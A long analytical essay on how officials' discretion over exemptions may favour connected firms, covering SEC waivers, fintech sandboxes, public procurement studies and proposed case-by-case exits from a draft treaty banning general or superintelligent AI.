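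According to a comparison that Roll Call prepared with Velikonja for *Wall Street Regulator Coddles Big Banks but Clobbers Small Firms* (2018), the SEC had reached 565 settlements since 2008 that closed firms or took away their trading privileges, and nearly all involved smaller firms. Major banks and investment firms had received most of the nearly 200 waivers granted in the previous ten years. The difference could reflect unequal treatment or different violations, since a small firm may exist mainly to defraud its customers, while a large bank may have one dishonest department among hundreds of honest ones.

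### Waivers as part of a settlement

Velikonja doubts that large firms deserve more waivers because they are less likely to break the law again or because disqualifying them would harm many innocent people. Some large firms offend repeatedly, and she argues that competitors can usually serve a disqualified firm's clients. She accepts that some waivers are clearly justified. For instance, if a private equity firm breaks the law, the rules can also disqualify companies in which it owns only a 20% stake.

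She suggests instead that large firms got waivers because they would otherwise have refused to settle. In 2009, Bank of America was negotiating with the SEC over its purchase of the investment bank Merrill Lynch. The bank insisted that it could not operate without a waiver and would not settle unless it got one. The SEC eventually agreed. When the SEC disqualified Bank of America under the same provision in 2014, the bank was not noticeably harmed, which suggests that it had exaggerated its need for a waiver in 2009.

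Officials could grant more waivers to large firms simply to finish their cases, without wanting to help them. A large bank can afford years of litigation, and the SEC has limited staff, so the bank's threat not to settle is credible. A small broker that made the same threat might run out of money before trial. This explanation requires neither political contributions nor better information.

Bank of America is a single example, and bargaining cannot explain every generous decision. In 2018, Elon Musk settled SEC charges that he had lied about a pending acquisition of Tesla. The settlement disqualified Tesla and three private companies that he controlled, including SpaceX. SEC staff promptly granted waivers to all four, although Velikonja found that the private companies had openly stated in their requests that they had taken no remedial action. Their waivers are hard to reconcile with a test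 based on what a firm has done to prevent another violation, although the private companies had not committed the violation themselves.

Velikonja supported a bill that would have separated the waiver decision from the settlement. Under the bill, the commissioners would have decided each request after a public hearing, without considering the direct cost to the disqualified firm. Knight objected to a similar proposal because hearings would be expensive for both sides and because Congress had deliberately made disqualification broad, expecting the SEC to grant waivers where disqualification served no purpose.

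In September 2025, the SEC moved the other way and again allowed firms to make a settlement offer conditional on a waiver. Its earlier practice, restored in 2021, was to consider settlements and waivers separately, according to Mondaq's *SEC Reauthorizes Defendants to Condition Enforcement Settlement Offers on Receiving Waivers*. The law firm Gibson Dunn welcomes the change because defendants no longer have to settle without knowing whether they will lose their privileges. This benefits defendants of any size, but it also gives those that can afford a trial a formal way to demand a waiver in exchange for settling.

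*Reforming the SEC's Waiver Process to Support Efficient and Fair Markets*, a paper by the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), which represents large financial firms among others, proposes a regulation to reduce the SEC's discretion. The regulation would list the factors the SEC will consider and presume that certain requests should be granted. Clear criteria could help small firms as much as large ones, since firms would have less to negotiate with SEC staff. But if the presumption mainly covered violations typical of large banks, it would make their current advantage part of the regulation.

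### Connections that waiver records can miss

*Dangerous Liaisons* (2013), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, examined former SEC employees. Between 2001 and 2010, about 400 of them filed nearly 2,000 statements saying that they planned to represent a client or employer before the SEC, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *The Revolving Door at the SEC* (2013). They had to file these statements only for two years after leaving, so the true number of contacts was probably much higher. None of these findings measures political connections directly.

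The group also examined 64 waivers that the SEC had granted to well-known seasoned issuers. Granted waivers alone cannot show whether hiring a former official improves a firm's chances, because refused firms may have hired former officials just as often. Even if firms that hired former officials succeeded more often, the reason could be innocent, since a former SEC lawyer knows what evidence the staff want to see.

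Prosecutors or journalists sometimes uncover an explicit quid pro quo. Mercatus Center's *The Effect of Interest Group Pressure on Favorable Regulatory Decisions* describes one involving a certificate of need, a permit that some US states require before a hospital can expand. Officials were going to reject the application, but approved it in May 2004 as part of a kickback scheme. The permit was a licence rather than a waiver, but officials had similar discretion over it. Such a case proves that a quid pro quo can happen, but doesn't show how often.

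Statistical research has come closer to answering that question for SEC enforcement than for waivers. A study by Maria Correia, which International Business Times reported, examined companies that had corrected their published accounts between 1996 and 2006. Politically connected companies were less likely to face SEC enforcement and received lower penalties when they did. An extra $1 million in PAC contributions over five years was associated with half the probability of prosecution. Few companies give that much, and those that do may differ from others in ways that also affect enforcement.

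In a study discussed in Audit Analytics' *Is the SEC Captured?*, Jonas Heese, Mozaffar Khan and Karthik Ramanna found the opposite pattern at an earlier stage of supervision. SEC staff were more likely to send politically connected companies letters questioning their accounts, which is hard to explain if staff were protecting them. Staff may have scrutinised these companies more closely while senior officials remained reluctant to prosecute them, or Correia's result may have a cause other than political influence.

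If connections help a company avoid prosecution by the SEC, they also affect who needs a waiver, because a company that is never prosecuted keeps its privileges and has no reason to apply. The best-connected companies could then be rare among applicants, and a study that compared only applicants would miss the main advantage of being connected.

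## Who is admitted to regulatory sandboxes

Tariff exclusions and most of the waivers described so far go to firms that already do business under the rule being waived. Regulatory sandboxes, which let firms test new products under supervision with relaxed rules, also attract firms that have barely started trading. Few of these start-ups have a PAC or a lobbyist, but a regulator chooses each participant, and a place can be worth a lot to a young company.

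### How the UK regulator chooses firms

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial services in the UK, opened the first regulatory sandbox to applications in June 2016. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) lists five tests for admission:

- the firm carries out financial services business in the UK, or supports a firm that does;
- its idea is genuinely innovative;
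- consumers would benefit in some identifiable way;
- the firm needs the sandbox to test the idea;
- it is ready to start testing.

Officials can assess the first criterion by checking the law, but the others require judgement. Having to show a need for a sandbox should count against large banks, which have their own compliance departments. The readiness criterion probably favours them, because a start-up may still be looking for partners or customers. Nine of the first 50 firms the FCA admitted never managed to run a test, some because they could not secure a partnership they needed.

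Each admitted firm gets a case officer, who helps design the test and explains which rules apply. The FCA can also waive a rule, give formal guidance or promise not to take enforcement action. It has most often used a restricted authorisation, a licence that covers only the test and has lighter requirements than a full one. A start-up in the sandbox therefore still has to follow many of the usual rules.

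The FCA originally admitted firms in cohorts, but since 2021 firms have been able to apply at any time. The FCA's *Freedom of Information* (2026), a reply to a public request, gives the numbers of applications and acceptances.

| Period | Applications | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort 1 (July 2016) | 69 | 24 | 35% |
| Cohort 2 (January 2017) | 77 | 31 | 40% |
| Cohort 3 (June 2017) | 61 | 18 | 30% |
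| Cohort 4 (July 2018) | 69 | 29 | 42% |
| Cohort 5 (April 2019) | 99 | 29 | 29% |
| Cohort 6 (July 2020) | 68 | 22 | 32% |
| Cohort 7 (June 2021) | 58 | 13 | 22% |
| After cohort 7, to December 2022 | 77 | 2 | 3% |
| April 2023 to March 2024 | 43 | 4 | 9% |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 52 | 16 | 31% |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 142 | 14 | 10% |

The FCA accepted a third of applications to the seven cohorts, but only 10% in the year to March 2026. Applications nearly tripled that year while acceptances fell slightly. Some applicants were still waiting for a decision, so the final rate may be higher. The rate may have dropped because applications were weaker or because the FCA had too few case officers. If staff time limits admissions, officials have to choose among firms that all meet the tests, which gives them more opportunity for favouritism.

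### The size and age of admitted firms

Most firms in the sandbox are small and young, but so are most applicants. FX News Group's *DLT, crypto at the core of most business models* reported FCA figures from 2022 in which 84% of applicants were start-ups not yet doing business. In 2025, 87% of applicants were start-ups with fewer than ten employees, according to the FCA's *Innovation Insights*. Both figures also include applicants to Innovation Pathways, a service that advises firms on how the rules apply to them.

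Large firms can also get in. The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox accepted firms* lists Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, Nationwide and NatWest. Five of the 29 firms in the fourth cohort (17%) were large, according to Finextra's *FCA welcomes firms working on crypto-assets to latest sandbox cohort*.

To tell whether large firms have a better chance of admission, we would need to know their share of applicants in the same cohort. The nearest published figure is in the FCA's *10 Year Anniversary*, which covers the sandbox and Innovation Pathways up to the end of 2023. Among applicants from the payments sector, 6% were established firms and 94% were new entrants. If 6% of the fourth cohort's 69 applicants had been large firms, only about four large firms would have applied, but the FCA accepted five. Large firms must therefore have made up more than 6% of that cohort's applicants. They may also have had a higher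 acceptance rate, but we can't tell from these figures.

Experience with regulation may matter more than size. The consulting firm Deloitte and the trade body Innovate Finance surveyed current and past sandbox participants. Most found the authorisation process daunting, and start-ups with no experience of financial regulation struggled more than the rest, according to Finextra's *Want to join the FCA sandbox?*. The survey probably understates the problem because it left out firms that failed to get in or never applied.

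### What a place in the sandbox is worth

Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the regulatory sandbox*, measured how much more capital firms raised after entering the FCA's sandbox. They looked up firms from the first five cohorts in PitchBook, a commercial database of investment deals. They excluded eight firms that were large or listed, or belonged to such firms, and those with missing information. They followed the remaining 56 from the start of 2014 to mid-2019. The median firm was four years old.

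Their first method uses the fact that firms entered at different times. A firm that entered in November 2016 can be compared with one that entered in April 2019, during the period when only the first was in the sandbox. The FCA eventually accepted both, so the comparison avoids the differences between accepted and rejected firms. In simplified form, the model is

Y = β × S + firm effect + quarter effect + error

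where Y measures the capital a firm raised in a quarter, and S is 0 before the firm enters the sandbox and 1 afterwards. The firm effect removes anything about the firm that stays the same, such as its location. The quarter effect removes changes that affect every firm, such as an investment boom. What remains, β, is the extra change after entry.

For their second method, Cornelli and colleagues started with about 1,400 financial technology firms that had never been in the sandbox. They grouped firms by age, industry, location, business status and the sex of the chief executive, and compared each sandbox firm only with non-sandbox firms in the same group. They found 158 matches for 54 sandbox firms.

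Both methods gave an increase of about 15% in capital raised. Entry also increased a firm's chance of raising any capital in a given quarter by 3.1 percentage points, or about 50% relative to the average of 6.1%. Funding rose within a quarter of entry, and the effect faded after about two years.

The two results conflict if we read the 15% literally. If a firm raises capital in 9.2% of quarters instead of 6.1%, and its deals stay the same size, the average amount it raises rises by about 50%. The 15% comes from a model of the logarithm of one plus the amount raised, which can include the many quarters when a firm raised nothing. With so many zeros, the estimate depends partly on whether amounts are measured in, for example, dollars or thousands of dollars, so it is not a true percentage. Cornelli and colleagues report that other ways of handling the zeros support their conclusion, but the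 50% increase in the chance of raising capital is easier to interpret.

These estimates measure what admission is worth to a firm. They cannot show who gets in, because the study has no data on rejected applicants. They could also be too high, because the FCA selects innovative firms with well-developed test plans, and investors look for the same qualities. The firm effect controls for constant differences between firms, but not for changes that coincide with entry. For example, a start-up may apply to the sandbox when its product is ready, which is also when it would look for investors.

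Cornelli and colleagues found no sign that firms were already raising more capital in the year before they entered the sandbox. This makes gradual improvement before entry unlikely, but a firm could still have become ready to launch just before it entered. The comparison with firms outside the sandbox is weaker on this point, because some of them may have had no product ready to test. A better comparison would use applicants that the FCA only narrowly rejected.

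*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the study, also reports that sandbox firms were more likely to survive than comparable firms and registered more patents. Selection could explain part of this too, since a regulator good at spotting promising firms would choose those most likely to last.

Both versions found that smaller and younger firms gained more from entry, and that much of the new money came from foreign and first-time investors. Firms gained less if their chief executive had a background in financial law. Cornelli and colleagues conclude that admission reassured investors who knew little about a firm, and that case officers reduced firms' cost of understanding the rules. If so, a regulator can give a firm an advantage by admitting it, even without relaxing any rules. A large bank has less to gain, because investors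 already know it and it employs its own lawyers.

### Selection at Brazil's central bank

The Central Bank of Brazil received 52 proposals for its first sandbox, which began in December 2021, and authorised seven. It had planned for up to ten and could have added five more, so it did not turn projects away for lack of places. Its criteria included how innovative and risky a project was, how far it had developed, and the applicant's technical capacity and governance. An established company would find it easier than a start-up to show technical capacity and good governance.

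Three of the seven projects came from large groups. Itaucard, part of the Itaú banking group, tested credit card payments through Pix, Brazil's instant payment system. Mercado Pago, the payments arm of the online retailer Mercado Libre, tested cash deposits at shops. The American bank JP Morgan tested currency payments between financial institutions.

Researchers who read 28 published briefing notes from the committee that ran the sandbox concluded that it had mostly benefited well-funded companies. They noted that applicants had to prepare detailed documents and might have to present their project to the committee, and that admitted companies had to report on their tests. These requirements are harder for a small firm to meet.

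As with the SEC's waivers, the successes alone cannot show whether large companies had a better chance, and the researchers do not say how many of the 52 proposals came from them. If large companies submitted 20, their success rate would be 15%, close to the 13% for everyone else. If they submitted only five, it would be 60%, compared with 9% for everyone else.

The briefing notes give some reasons for refusal. The committee excluded certain projects because they needed a change in the law, which the central bank had no power to make. It also discussed whether some projects might distort the market. The researchers did not examine whether applicants had political connections.

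### Admission as a privilege over rivals

Brian Knight and Trace Mitchell argue in *The Sandbox Paradox* that sandboxes are unfair to competitors almost by design. A sandbox has to offer firms some benefit or none would join, but any benefit to one firm puts its rivals at a disadvantage. A participant can start winning customers while competitors are still applying for a full licence. It also gets free advice from the regulator that others would have to buy from a law firm, and it may face less risk of enforcement for the same conduct.

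Admission to a sandbox is worth more when fewer firms have it. Knight and Mitchell therefore expect participants to want the regulator to keep others out, and warn that officials could restrict entry to get something from firms that want to join. They present this quid pro quo channel as a risk and note that there was little data to test it.

Knight and Mitchell are also concerned about the requirement that applicants be innovative. The FCA prefers products with few comparable competitors, so the second firm to develop an idea may fail a test that the first one passed. Regulators may also be poor judges of what counts as innovative. They concede that a firm with a traditional product usually has less doubt about how the rules apply to it, and so less need for a sandbox. But a firm can face legal uncertainty for reasons unrelated to new technology.

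They propose several remedies:

- **Open admission.** Any firm that meets objective criteria could enter without approval. Australia's first sandbox worked roughly like this. Firms notified the regulator and then had to follow fixed limits on customers and transactions.
- **Equal treatment of competitors.** If one firm has already been in the sandbox, this should count in favour of a similar firm that applies later, as it did in sandboxes run by Utah and the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.
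- **Reasons and appeals.** Regulators should explain refusals, as Utah requires, and let firms appeal or correct the problem and apply again.
- **Group applications.** A trade association could apply for all its members.
- **Shared lessons.** Regulators should publish the legal analysis they give participants, leaving out trade secrets.
- **Short tests.** A firm should stay only as long as it needs to answer the regulatory question.

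Open admission would do the most to limit favouritism, because it exempts a whole class of firms rather than individual ones. But it also gives the regulator less chance to stop a risky product before customers use it. In September 2020, Australia gave officials back some discretion by adding tests of innovation and public benefit and allowing its regulator 30 days to block a firm that did not meet the criteria. Knight and Mitchell acknowledge that even fixed criteria can favour certain firms if the regulator sets them too high or writes them with a particular business in mind.

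Allowing group applications could simply shift the advantage from one firm to the members of one trade association, because few associations represent every competitor. Appeals would help firms that can afford to pursue them, while written reasons for a refusal would help any rejected applicant.

The evidence from the UK partly addresses Knight and Mitchell's concern about competition. If small, young firms gain the most from entering a sandbox, it could help them compete with established banks. But it would not help a start-up that the regulator rejected in favour of another, and the rejected firm may be the participant's closest rival.

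### Sandboxes for AI

The FCA's Supercharged Sandbox gives firms data and tools for developing AI products. The FCA says it received 132 applications in 2025 and accepted 17% of them, or about 22. The sandbox does not exempt firms from rules, so favouritism in admissions would be more like favouritism in awarding grants than in giving exemptions.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires member states to provide AI sandboxes. Member states must give priority to small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, that have an office in the EU and meet the criteria for admission. This counteracts some of the advantages of size, but officials still have to choose among small firms, which can also have well-connected investors.

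In the United States, Utah passed a law in 2024 that lets its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy relax rules for individual companies through negotiated agreements. The first agreement went to ElizaChat, which was developing a mental health chatbot for teenagers. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 created a sandbox where companies can test AI systems for up to 36 months, run by the state's Department of Information Resources.

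The SANDBOX Act, as Senator Ted Cruz introduced it in September 2025, would let AI companies apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for temporary waivers from federal rules. The agencies responsible for those rules would review the requests, but a company could appeal a refusal to the office's director.

This arrangement would bring the decision closer to elected politicians than the FCA's does. The director is a presidential appointee who works in the White House, and might know or care more about a company's political support than a case officer would. Appeals could also correct agencies that refuse good requests because they are too cautious. To tell whether the director was correcting an agency or favoring a politically connected company, outsiders would need to see the agency's reasons for refusing and the director's reasons for overruling it.

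### The missing evidence on political connections

Neither Cornelli and colleagues nor Knight and Mitchell tested whether politically connected firms are more likely to get into a sandbox. The FCA's public records are not enough to test this, because they name the firms it accepted but not the ones it rejected. For applications, the FCA publishes only totals and data on which criteria unsuccessful applicants failed to meet.

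A researcher would need a list of all applicants, including those that were rejected or withdrew, with the date, the product, the assessment under each criterion and the official who decided. The researcher could then match the firms to political donations, lobbying records, meetings with ministers and the past jobs of directors and advisers. Investors' connections would matter too, because a firm with fewer than ten employees is unlikely to have its own lobbyist. The UK lobbying register covers consultants who lobby for clients but not a company's own staff, so it would miss many contacts.

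The test would be much stronger if officials scored each application before making a decision, because the researcher could then compare connected and unconnected firms with the same score. A higher acceptance rate for the connected firms would suggest favouritism in the final decision. The scores could also be biased, so it would help to have outside experts rescore the applications without knowing who submitted them.

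Researchers can also see how admitted firms perform, a measure of merit that tariff records rarely contain. If officials favoured connected firms, the weakest connected firms admitted should be less likely to complete their tests or obtain a full licence than the weakest unconnected ones. But connections might also help a firm after it enters, for example in getting the licence, which would hide the difference. Consumers' continued use of the product would be a better measure because it depends less on officials.

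Small numbers would make it difficult to study any single sandbox. By the end of 2023, the FCA had accepted 172 of 629 applications, or 27%. If 30 of those applications had come from connected firms, a researcher could confidently rule out chance only if their acceptance rate were at least about 16 percentage points higher than everyone else's. Combining sandboxes from several countries would provide more applications, but regulators would first have to record and release comparable data on the firms they turned down.

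## Natural experiments that widened or narrowed officials' discretion

Studies of exclusions, waivers and sandboxes can show whether connected firms win more often, but not how much of their advantage comes from officials' discretion. To measure that, researchers would need to compare requests that officials decided freely with similar requests that they decided by a fixed rule. Few exemption programmes include both kinds. Comparing the USTR and Commerce programmes does not isolate the effect of discretion, because the two agencies also differed in their criteria and procedures. The size limit for fuel exemptions does not help either, because refineries above it cannot get an exemption.

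Public purchasing provides a better comparison. When a government buys road repairs or office computers, the law often requires an open auction for contracts above a certain value but lets officials choose which firms to invite to bid on smaller ones. The same officials therefore buy similar things with and without discretion. Governments have also moved these limits, giving officials more or less discretion over some contracts from a known date. Economists call such a change a natural experiment because it resembles an experiment, although nobody designed it as one.

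### Comparing contracts around a legal limit

Suppose officials may choose the bidders only for contracts below €500,000. Contracts worth €490,000 and €510,000 should otherwise differ little, so if connected firms win more often just below the limit, discretion is the likely cause. This comparison is called a regression discontinuity design.

Comparing contracts just above and just below the limit fails if officials can choose which side a contract falls on. They usually estimate the contract's value themselves, so an official who wants to pick the bidders can price a €520,000 job at €495,000. Contracts then pile up just below the limit, which economists call bunching. Bunching shows that officials want to avoid the auction, perhaps only because auctions are slow and costly to run. It also makes the comparison unreliable, because if corrupt officials adjust values more often than honest ones,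 contracts just below the limit will go to worse firms even if discretion itself does no harm.

In 2006 the Czech Republic introduced a simplified procedure for smaller contracts, and in 2012 it halved the upper limit from 20 million crowns to 10 million (Palguta and Pertold 2016, *What does (a lack of) transparency in public procurement lead to?*). Officials adjusted contract values to stay under the limits. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, found that values bunched just below the new limits in construction and services, and to a lesser degree in goods. Among manipulated contracts, the probability that the winner was an anonymous firm, which can hide its owners, tripled. A hidden owner might be a politician or a friend of the official, but some owners want privacy for other reasons, so this is only suggestive evidence of favouritism.

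When a reform moves the limit, researchers can instead compare changes over time, using a method called difference-in-differences. In simplified form, the model is

Y = α + β₁ × Above + β₂ × Post + γ × (Above × Post) + controls + error

Y is an outcome, such as whether the winner is politically connected. Above is 1 for contracts over the old limit, and Post is 1 after the reform. Suppose connected firms' share of contracts over the old limit rises from 8% to 13% once officials gain discretion over them, while their share of smaller contracts rises from 8% to 9%. Then γ is the five-point rise minus the one-point rise, or 4 percentage points. The method assumes that the two shares would have changed by the same amount without the reform.

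### A higher limit in Italy

*Discretion and Supplier Selection in Public Procurement* (Baltrunaite, Giorgiantonio and colleagues, 2018) uses this method to study an Italian reform of July 2011. Municipalities could already negotiate public works contracts worth under €500,000, and the reform raised that limit to €1 million. Officials still had to consult at least ten firms for newly covered contracts and at least five for smaller ones. The study covers 9,079 contracts worth between €200,000 and €800,000, from 2009 to 2013.

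A firm counted as connected if one of its administrators or shareholders held or had held municipal office. Italian law bars mayors and councillors from owning or running a firm that wins work from their own municipality, so many of these ties were probably to former politicians or to politicians in other municipalities.

The reform increased the use of negotiation by 16 percentage points and the share of contracts won by connected firms by 3.6 points. Connected firms won about 8% of all contracts in the sample, so the 3.6-point rise is a relative increase of roughly 45%. If the reform worked only by replacing auctions with negotiations, each replacement raised the chance of a connected winner by more than 20 points (3.6 divided by 0.16). That seems very large, but it would make sense if officials negotiated mainly when they already had a connected firm in mind.

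Baltrunaite and colleagues also looked at the losing bidders for 3,750 contracts. The reform cut the average number of bidders by 13, from 42, but connected firms did not become more common among the losers. Officials were therefore choosing connected firms more often from a smaller but otherwise similar group. Most of the increase went to firms whose politicians shared the municipal government's political leaning, which resembles the partisan pattern Fotak and colleagues found in tariff exclusions.

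Winning firms were about 9% less productive than earlier winners, based on labour productivity in the year before the contract. If officials had favoured connected firms because they knew more about those firms' quality, the winners should have been at least as productive as before. However, the connected winners may not have been the less productive ones.

Contracts bunched below €500,000 both before and after the reform, so Baltrunaite and colleagues decided against simply comparing contracts on either side of that limit. Their estimates barely changed when they left out contracts within €25,000 of it. They found no sign that the two groups of contracts were diverging in the two years before the reform.

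The harm was concentrated in municipalities that scored poorly on an index of corruption risk, the education of politicians and officials, and past transparency. The average effect is therefore a poor guide to how a well-run office would use the same discretion.

### How much Hungarian officials would give up for discretion

In 2011, Hungary let public bodies skip open auctions for contracts expected to be worth less than 25 million forints (about $90,000), provided they invited at least three firms. Szucs (2017), in *Discretion and Corruption in Public Procurement*, studied about 51,000 contracts for goods and services from 2009 to 2014. After the reform, officials used high-discretion procedures for more than half of contracts, up from about 3.5%.

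After the reform, a large spike of contracts appeared just below the limit. Szucs therefore used the period before the reform to estimate which contracts officials had moved below the limit, and separated the effect of discretion from differences between officials who wanted it and those who did not.

| Effect of high discretion | Simple comparison at the limit | Corrected for sorting | Full model of officials' choices |
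|---|---|---|---|
| Price relative to expected value | 9% higher | 8% higher | 6% higher |
| Productivity of the winner | 32% lower | 12% lower | 10% lower |

(Szucs calculates these percentages from differences in logarithms, which slightly overstates the larger falls.) More than half of the apparent loss of productivity disappears after the correction. Officials who sought discretion tended to be ones who would have chosen less productive firms even in an open auction. They may have been corrupt or incompetent, but the most capable officials were probably not the keenest to use discretion.

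Discretion hardly changed the number of bidders, so weaker competition does not easily explain the higher prices. When at least one connected firm bid, connected firms were 28 percentage points more likely to win under high discretion. This figure is from the simple comparison, which does not correct for sorting, and it counts connections only for the 500 largest suppliers.

The spike also shows how much officials valued discretion, because some bought less than they needed in order to stay under the limit. Szucs estimates that they would give up 25 percentage points more of a contract's value for discretion when a connected firm took part. A wish to avoid paperwork cannot easily explain this difference, since an auction requires much the same paperwork whoever bids. Szucs also found a similar pattern when comparing product types in which connected firms were more and less common, which makes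 it less likely that the difference arose because connected firms were drawn to contracts with high discretion.

In simulations, the best limit was about 6 million forints, less than a quarter of the actual one. A low limit still saves the cost of auctions for small purchases, and officials who badly want discretion have to shrink their contracts to get it, so they handle less public money. The published version, *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (Szucs 2024), keeps the main findings and reports that high discretion benefits firms connected to the party in central government.

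### Discretion without measurable harm

Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo (2016) reached a more favourable conclusion about discretion in *The effect of discretion on procurement performance*, which studied Italian public works around an earlier limit of €300,000. In a summary for VoxEU, they explain that they excluded road works because contract values bunched around the limit, and kept types of construction that showed no bunching. They found that discretion made the same firm more likely to win repeatedly from the same public body. In their main sample, it had no effect on winners' discounts, the duration of the work or later cost increases. They found some evidence of longer delays, but it was not robust.

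Repeated wins could come from favouritism or from officials rehiring firms that had done good work. Coviello and colleagues found that firms with past wins finished later projects faster, and firms with a better record were more likely to win again. Both patterns were clearest below the limit, where officials had more freedom to choose. Discretion can therefore have benefits, because an open auction prevents an official from rehiring a reliable builder whose bid is slightly higher.

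The two Italian studies are compatible, since Baltrunaite and colleagues measured who won contracts and Coviello and colleagues mainly measured how the work went. Their results for cost overruns were also broadly similar. But Baltrunaite and colleagues found that municipalities often failed to report how projects turned out, and reported less often as discretion grew. If officials leave out their worst projects, the records will make discretion look safer than it is.

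Even bunching may have an innocent explanation. Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues found it among bodies run by appointed officials, such as ministries and the road authority, but not among those run by elected officials. They conclude that the appointed officials were mainly avoiding overly strict rules to get better results. The lack of bunching under elected officials conflicts with the earlier study by Baltrunaite and colleagues, which found bunching among municipalities, whose leaders are elected. However, the two studies covered different sets of contracts.

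Competition may determine whether discretion leads to corruption. In *Rules, discretion, and corruption in procurement*, Decarolis, Fisman and colleagues (2025) used confidential Italian records of firms and officials under investigation for corruption. Negotiated contracts were associated with corruption only when officials had also limited competition. Public bodies with at least one official under investigation used discretionary procedures less often. Decarolis and colleagues say this is consistent with a central monitor restricting discretion where corruption is more likely. Simply comparing places with more and less discretion could therefore make discretion look harmless. The records measure corruption imperfectly, because those investigated may not be guilty and successful corruption may never come to light.

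### A new president and new connections in South Korea

Firms usually choose their political connections, so connected firms may also differ from others in other ways. In South Korea, the 2007 presidential election changed which connections were useful without any action by firms. The winner, Lee Myung-bak, had studied at Korea University and run the builder Hyundai Engineering & Construction. After he took office, 12 of 42 major public corporations had chief executives from one of these two backgrounds, up from three, according to Daum's newspaper column *‘Guanxi’ and ‘parachutes’ differ little in the end*.

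Schoenherr (2019), in *Political Connections and Allocative Distortions*, found that these state firms then gave significantly more contracts to private companies whose chief executives belonged to the same network. The executives had attended the university or worked at Hyundai long before the election, so the companies could not have formed these ties to win the contracts.

Schoenherr found that connected companies carried out their contracts systematically worse and more often renegotiated the price upwards. That is hard to explain if they won mainly because their former classmates knew how good they were. It does not require bribes, though, since an executive may trust old colleagues too much.

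*The Rise of a Network* (Moon and Schoenherr, 2021) found that the advantage spread beyond government. After the election, private banks appointed executives from the president's alumni network, and these banks then lent more, at lower interest rates, to firms in the network. The study compared loans to the same firm from different banks, so the firm's own quality cannot explain the difference.

### Random audits as a check on officials

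Discretion may be less dangerous if officials expect someone to examine how they used it. Brazil tested this on a large scale by auditing how randomly chosen municipalities had spent federal money. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2016), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made later legal action 20% more likely, both in relative terms.

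Auditors can find corruption only in places they visit, so the study depends on municipalities that the lottery selected more than once. *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?* (Varella 2020) reports 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, which implies 292 repeat audits. Because selection was random, the municipalities audited again were probably not more honest to begin with, but some officials may have learned to hide corruption better. If so, the true reduction would be smaller than 8%. Avis and colleagues estimate that most of the effect came from fear of consequences other than losing an election, which matters for appointed officials because voters cannot remove them.

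Rigorous audits can also make officials more likely to choose procedures with high discretion, according to research by Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz cited by Szucs. A plausible reason is that auctions have more formal steps, so auditors can find more mistakes in them. An audit that checks only paperwork may push officials away from the procedure that best limits favouritism.

### From purchases to exemptions

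The purchasing studies support the concern that officials with more freedom to choose will use some of it to help connected firms. But we cannot infer from their estimates how large the effect would be for exemptions. Hungarian officials still had to invite three firms, and Italian officials five or ten, whereas an official deciding on an exemption may need to consider only the applicant. Most of the contracts were also small, and a firm would have more reason to seek a favour if an exemption were worth hundreds of millions.

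Exemption requests usually have no competing bids, unlike public building contracts. A public body that hires a favoured builder must turn down other bids, and if one was cheaper, the difference in price is on record.

An official who makes a bad purchase also has to deal with the consequences, such as a late bridge or a budget that runs out, but the harm from a bad exemption usually falls on someone else. When USTR excluded a product from tariffs, the Treasury lost revenue and the importer's competitors were put at a disadvantage, while USTR's budget stayed the same.

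The most important difference is what researchers can check later. Schoenherr could compare the cost and quality of contracts because the companies had to deliver something. If Commerce wrongly accepts that no US mill can make a type of steel, the importer brings it in without paying the tariff, and the mistake may never be discovered. A wrongful refusal may be even harder to detect if the applicant quietly drops a product. Some exemptions leave better evidence, including sandbox tests with measured results and pollution waivers for plants with working monitors. But where the danger is rare and severe, as it might be with an exemption from an AI ban, years without an accident would not show that the official was right to grant it.

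This also weakens Coviello and colleagues' case for discretion. In their account, officials use discretion well because they can see which firms performed well and hire them again. Officials who never learn whether an exemption was justified cannot reward good applicants this way, but they can still favour connected ones.

The same difficulty applies to audits. Brazilian auditors could follow federal money and check what it had bought, while auditors of exemptions would compare a decision with the evidence in the file. They can do this only if officials have to write down their reasons, including when they overrule their staff.

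## Case-by-case exits from a ban on general AI

A ban on general AI would forbid anyone from developing AI that can do most kinds of mental work people do. An exit would let one developer or project go ahead despite the ban. No such ban is in force, so nobody can measure who gets exits. The closest evidence about AI itself comes from draft bans and US licences for exporting AI chips.

Most of the drafts target superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people at almost everything. General AI would probably come first, but some of the drafts would stop development early enough to prevent it too.

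### What the draft bans allow

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with detailed exceptions. The drafters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, and want to halt progress before AI can automate AI research. The treaty's limits depend on how much computation a developer uses to train a system, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic.

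| Size of training run | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors from the United States and China must both approve in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, unless the treaty's technical body authorises a "carveout" |

By one estimate, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the ban would cover some training runs smaller than ones companies have already completed.

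To get approval for a medium-sized run, a developer would have to show the technical body all its training code and data, and use only techniques from an approved list. Above the ban's threshold, the technical body could authorise carveouts for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and any other activity that its Director-General "deemed safe". The United States and China could each veto a carveout.

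The named examples are mostly narrow uses of AI, but the last category is limited only by the Director-General's judgement. "Deemed safe" is at least as vague as "severe economic harm", which USTR never defined. A developer might also argue that it had to train a general system to evaluate that system's safety.

The two vetoes would make it hard for either government to win an exit for its own company alone. They would work less well if the governments traded approvals, each accepting the other's favoured project. A government could also veto a safe project to hold back a foreign rival.

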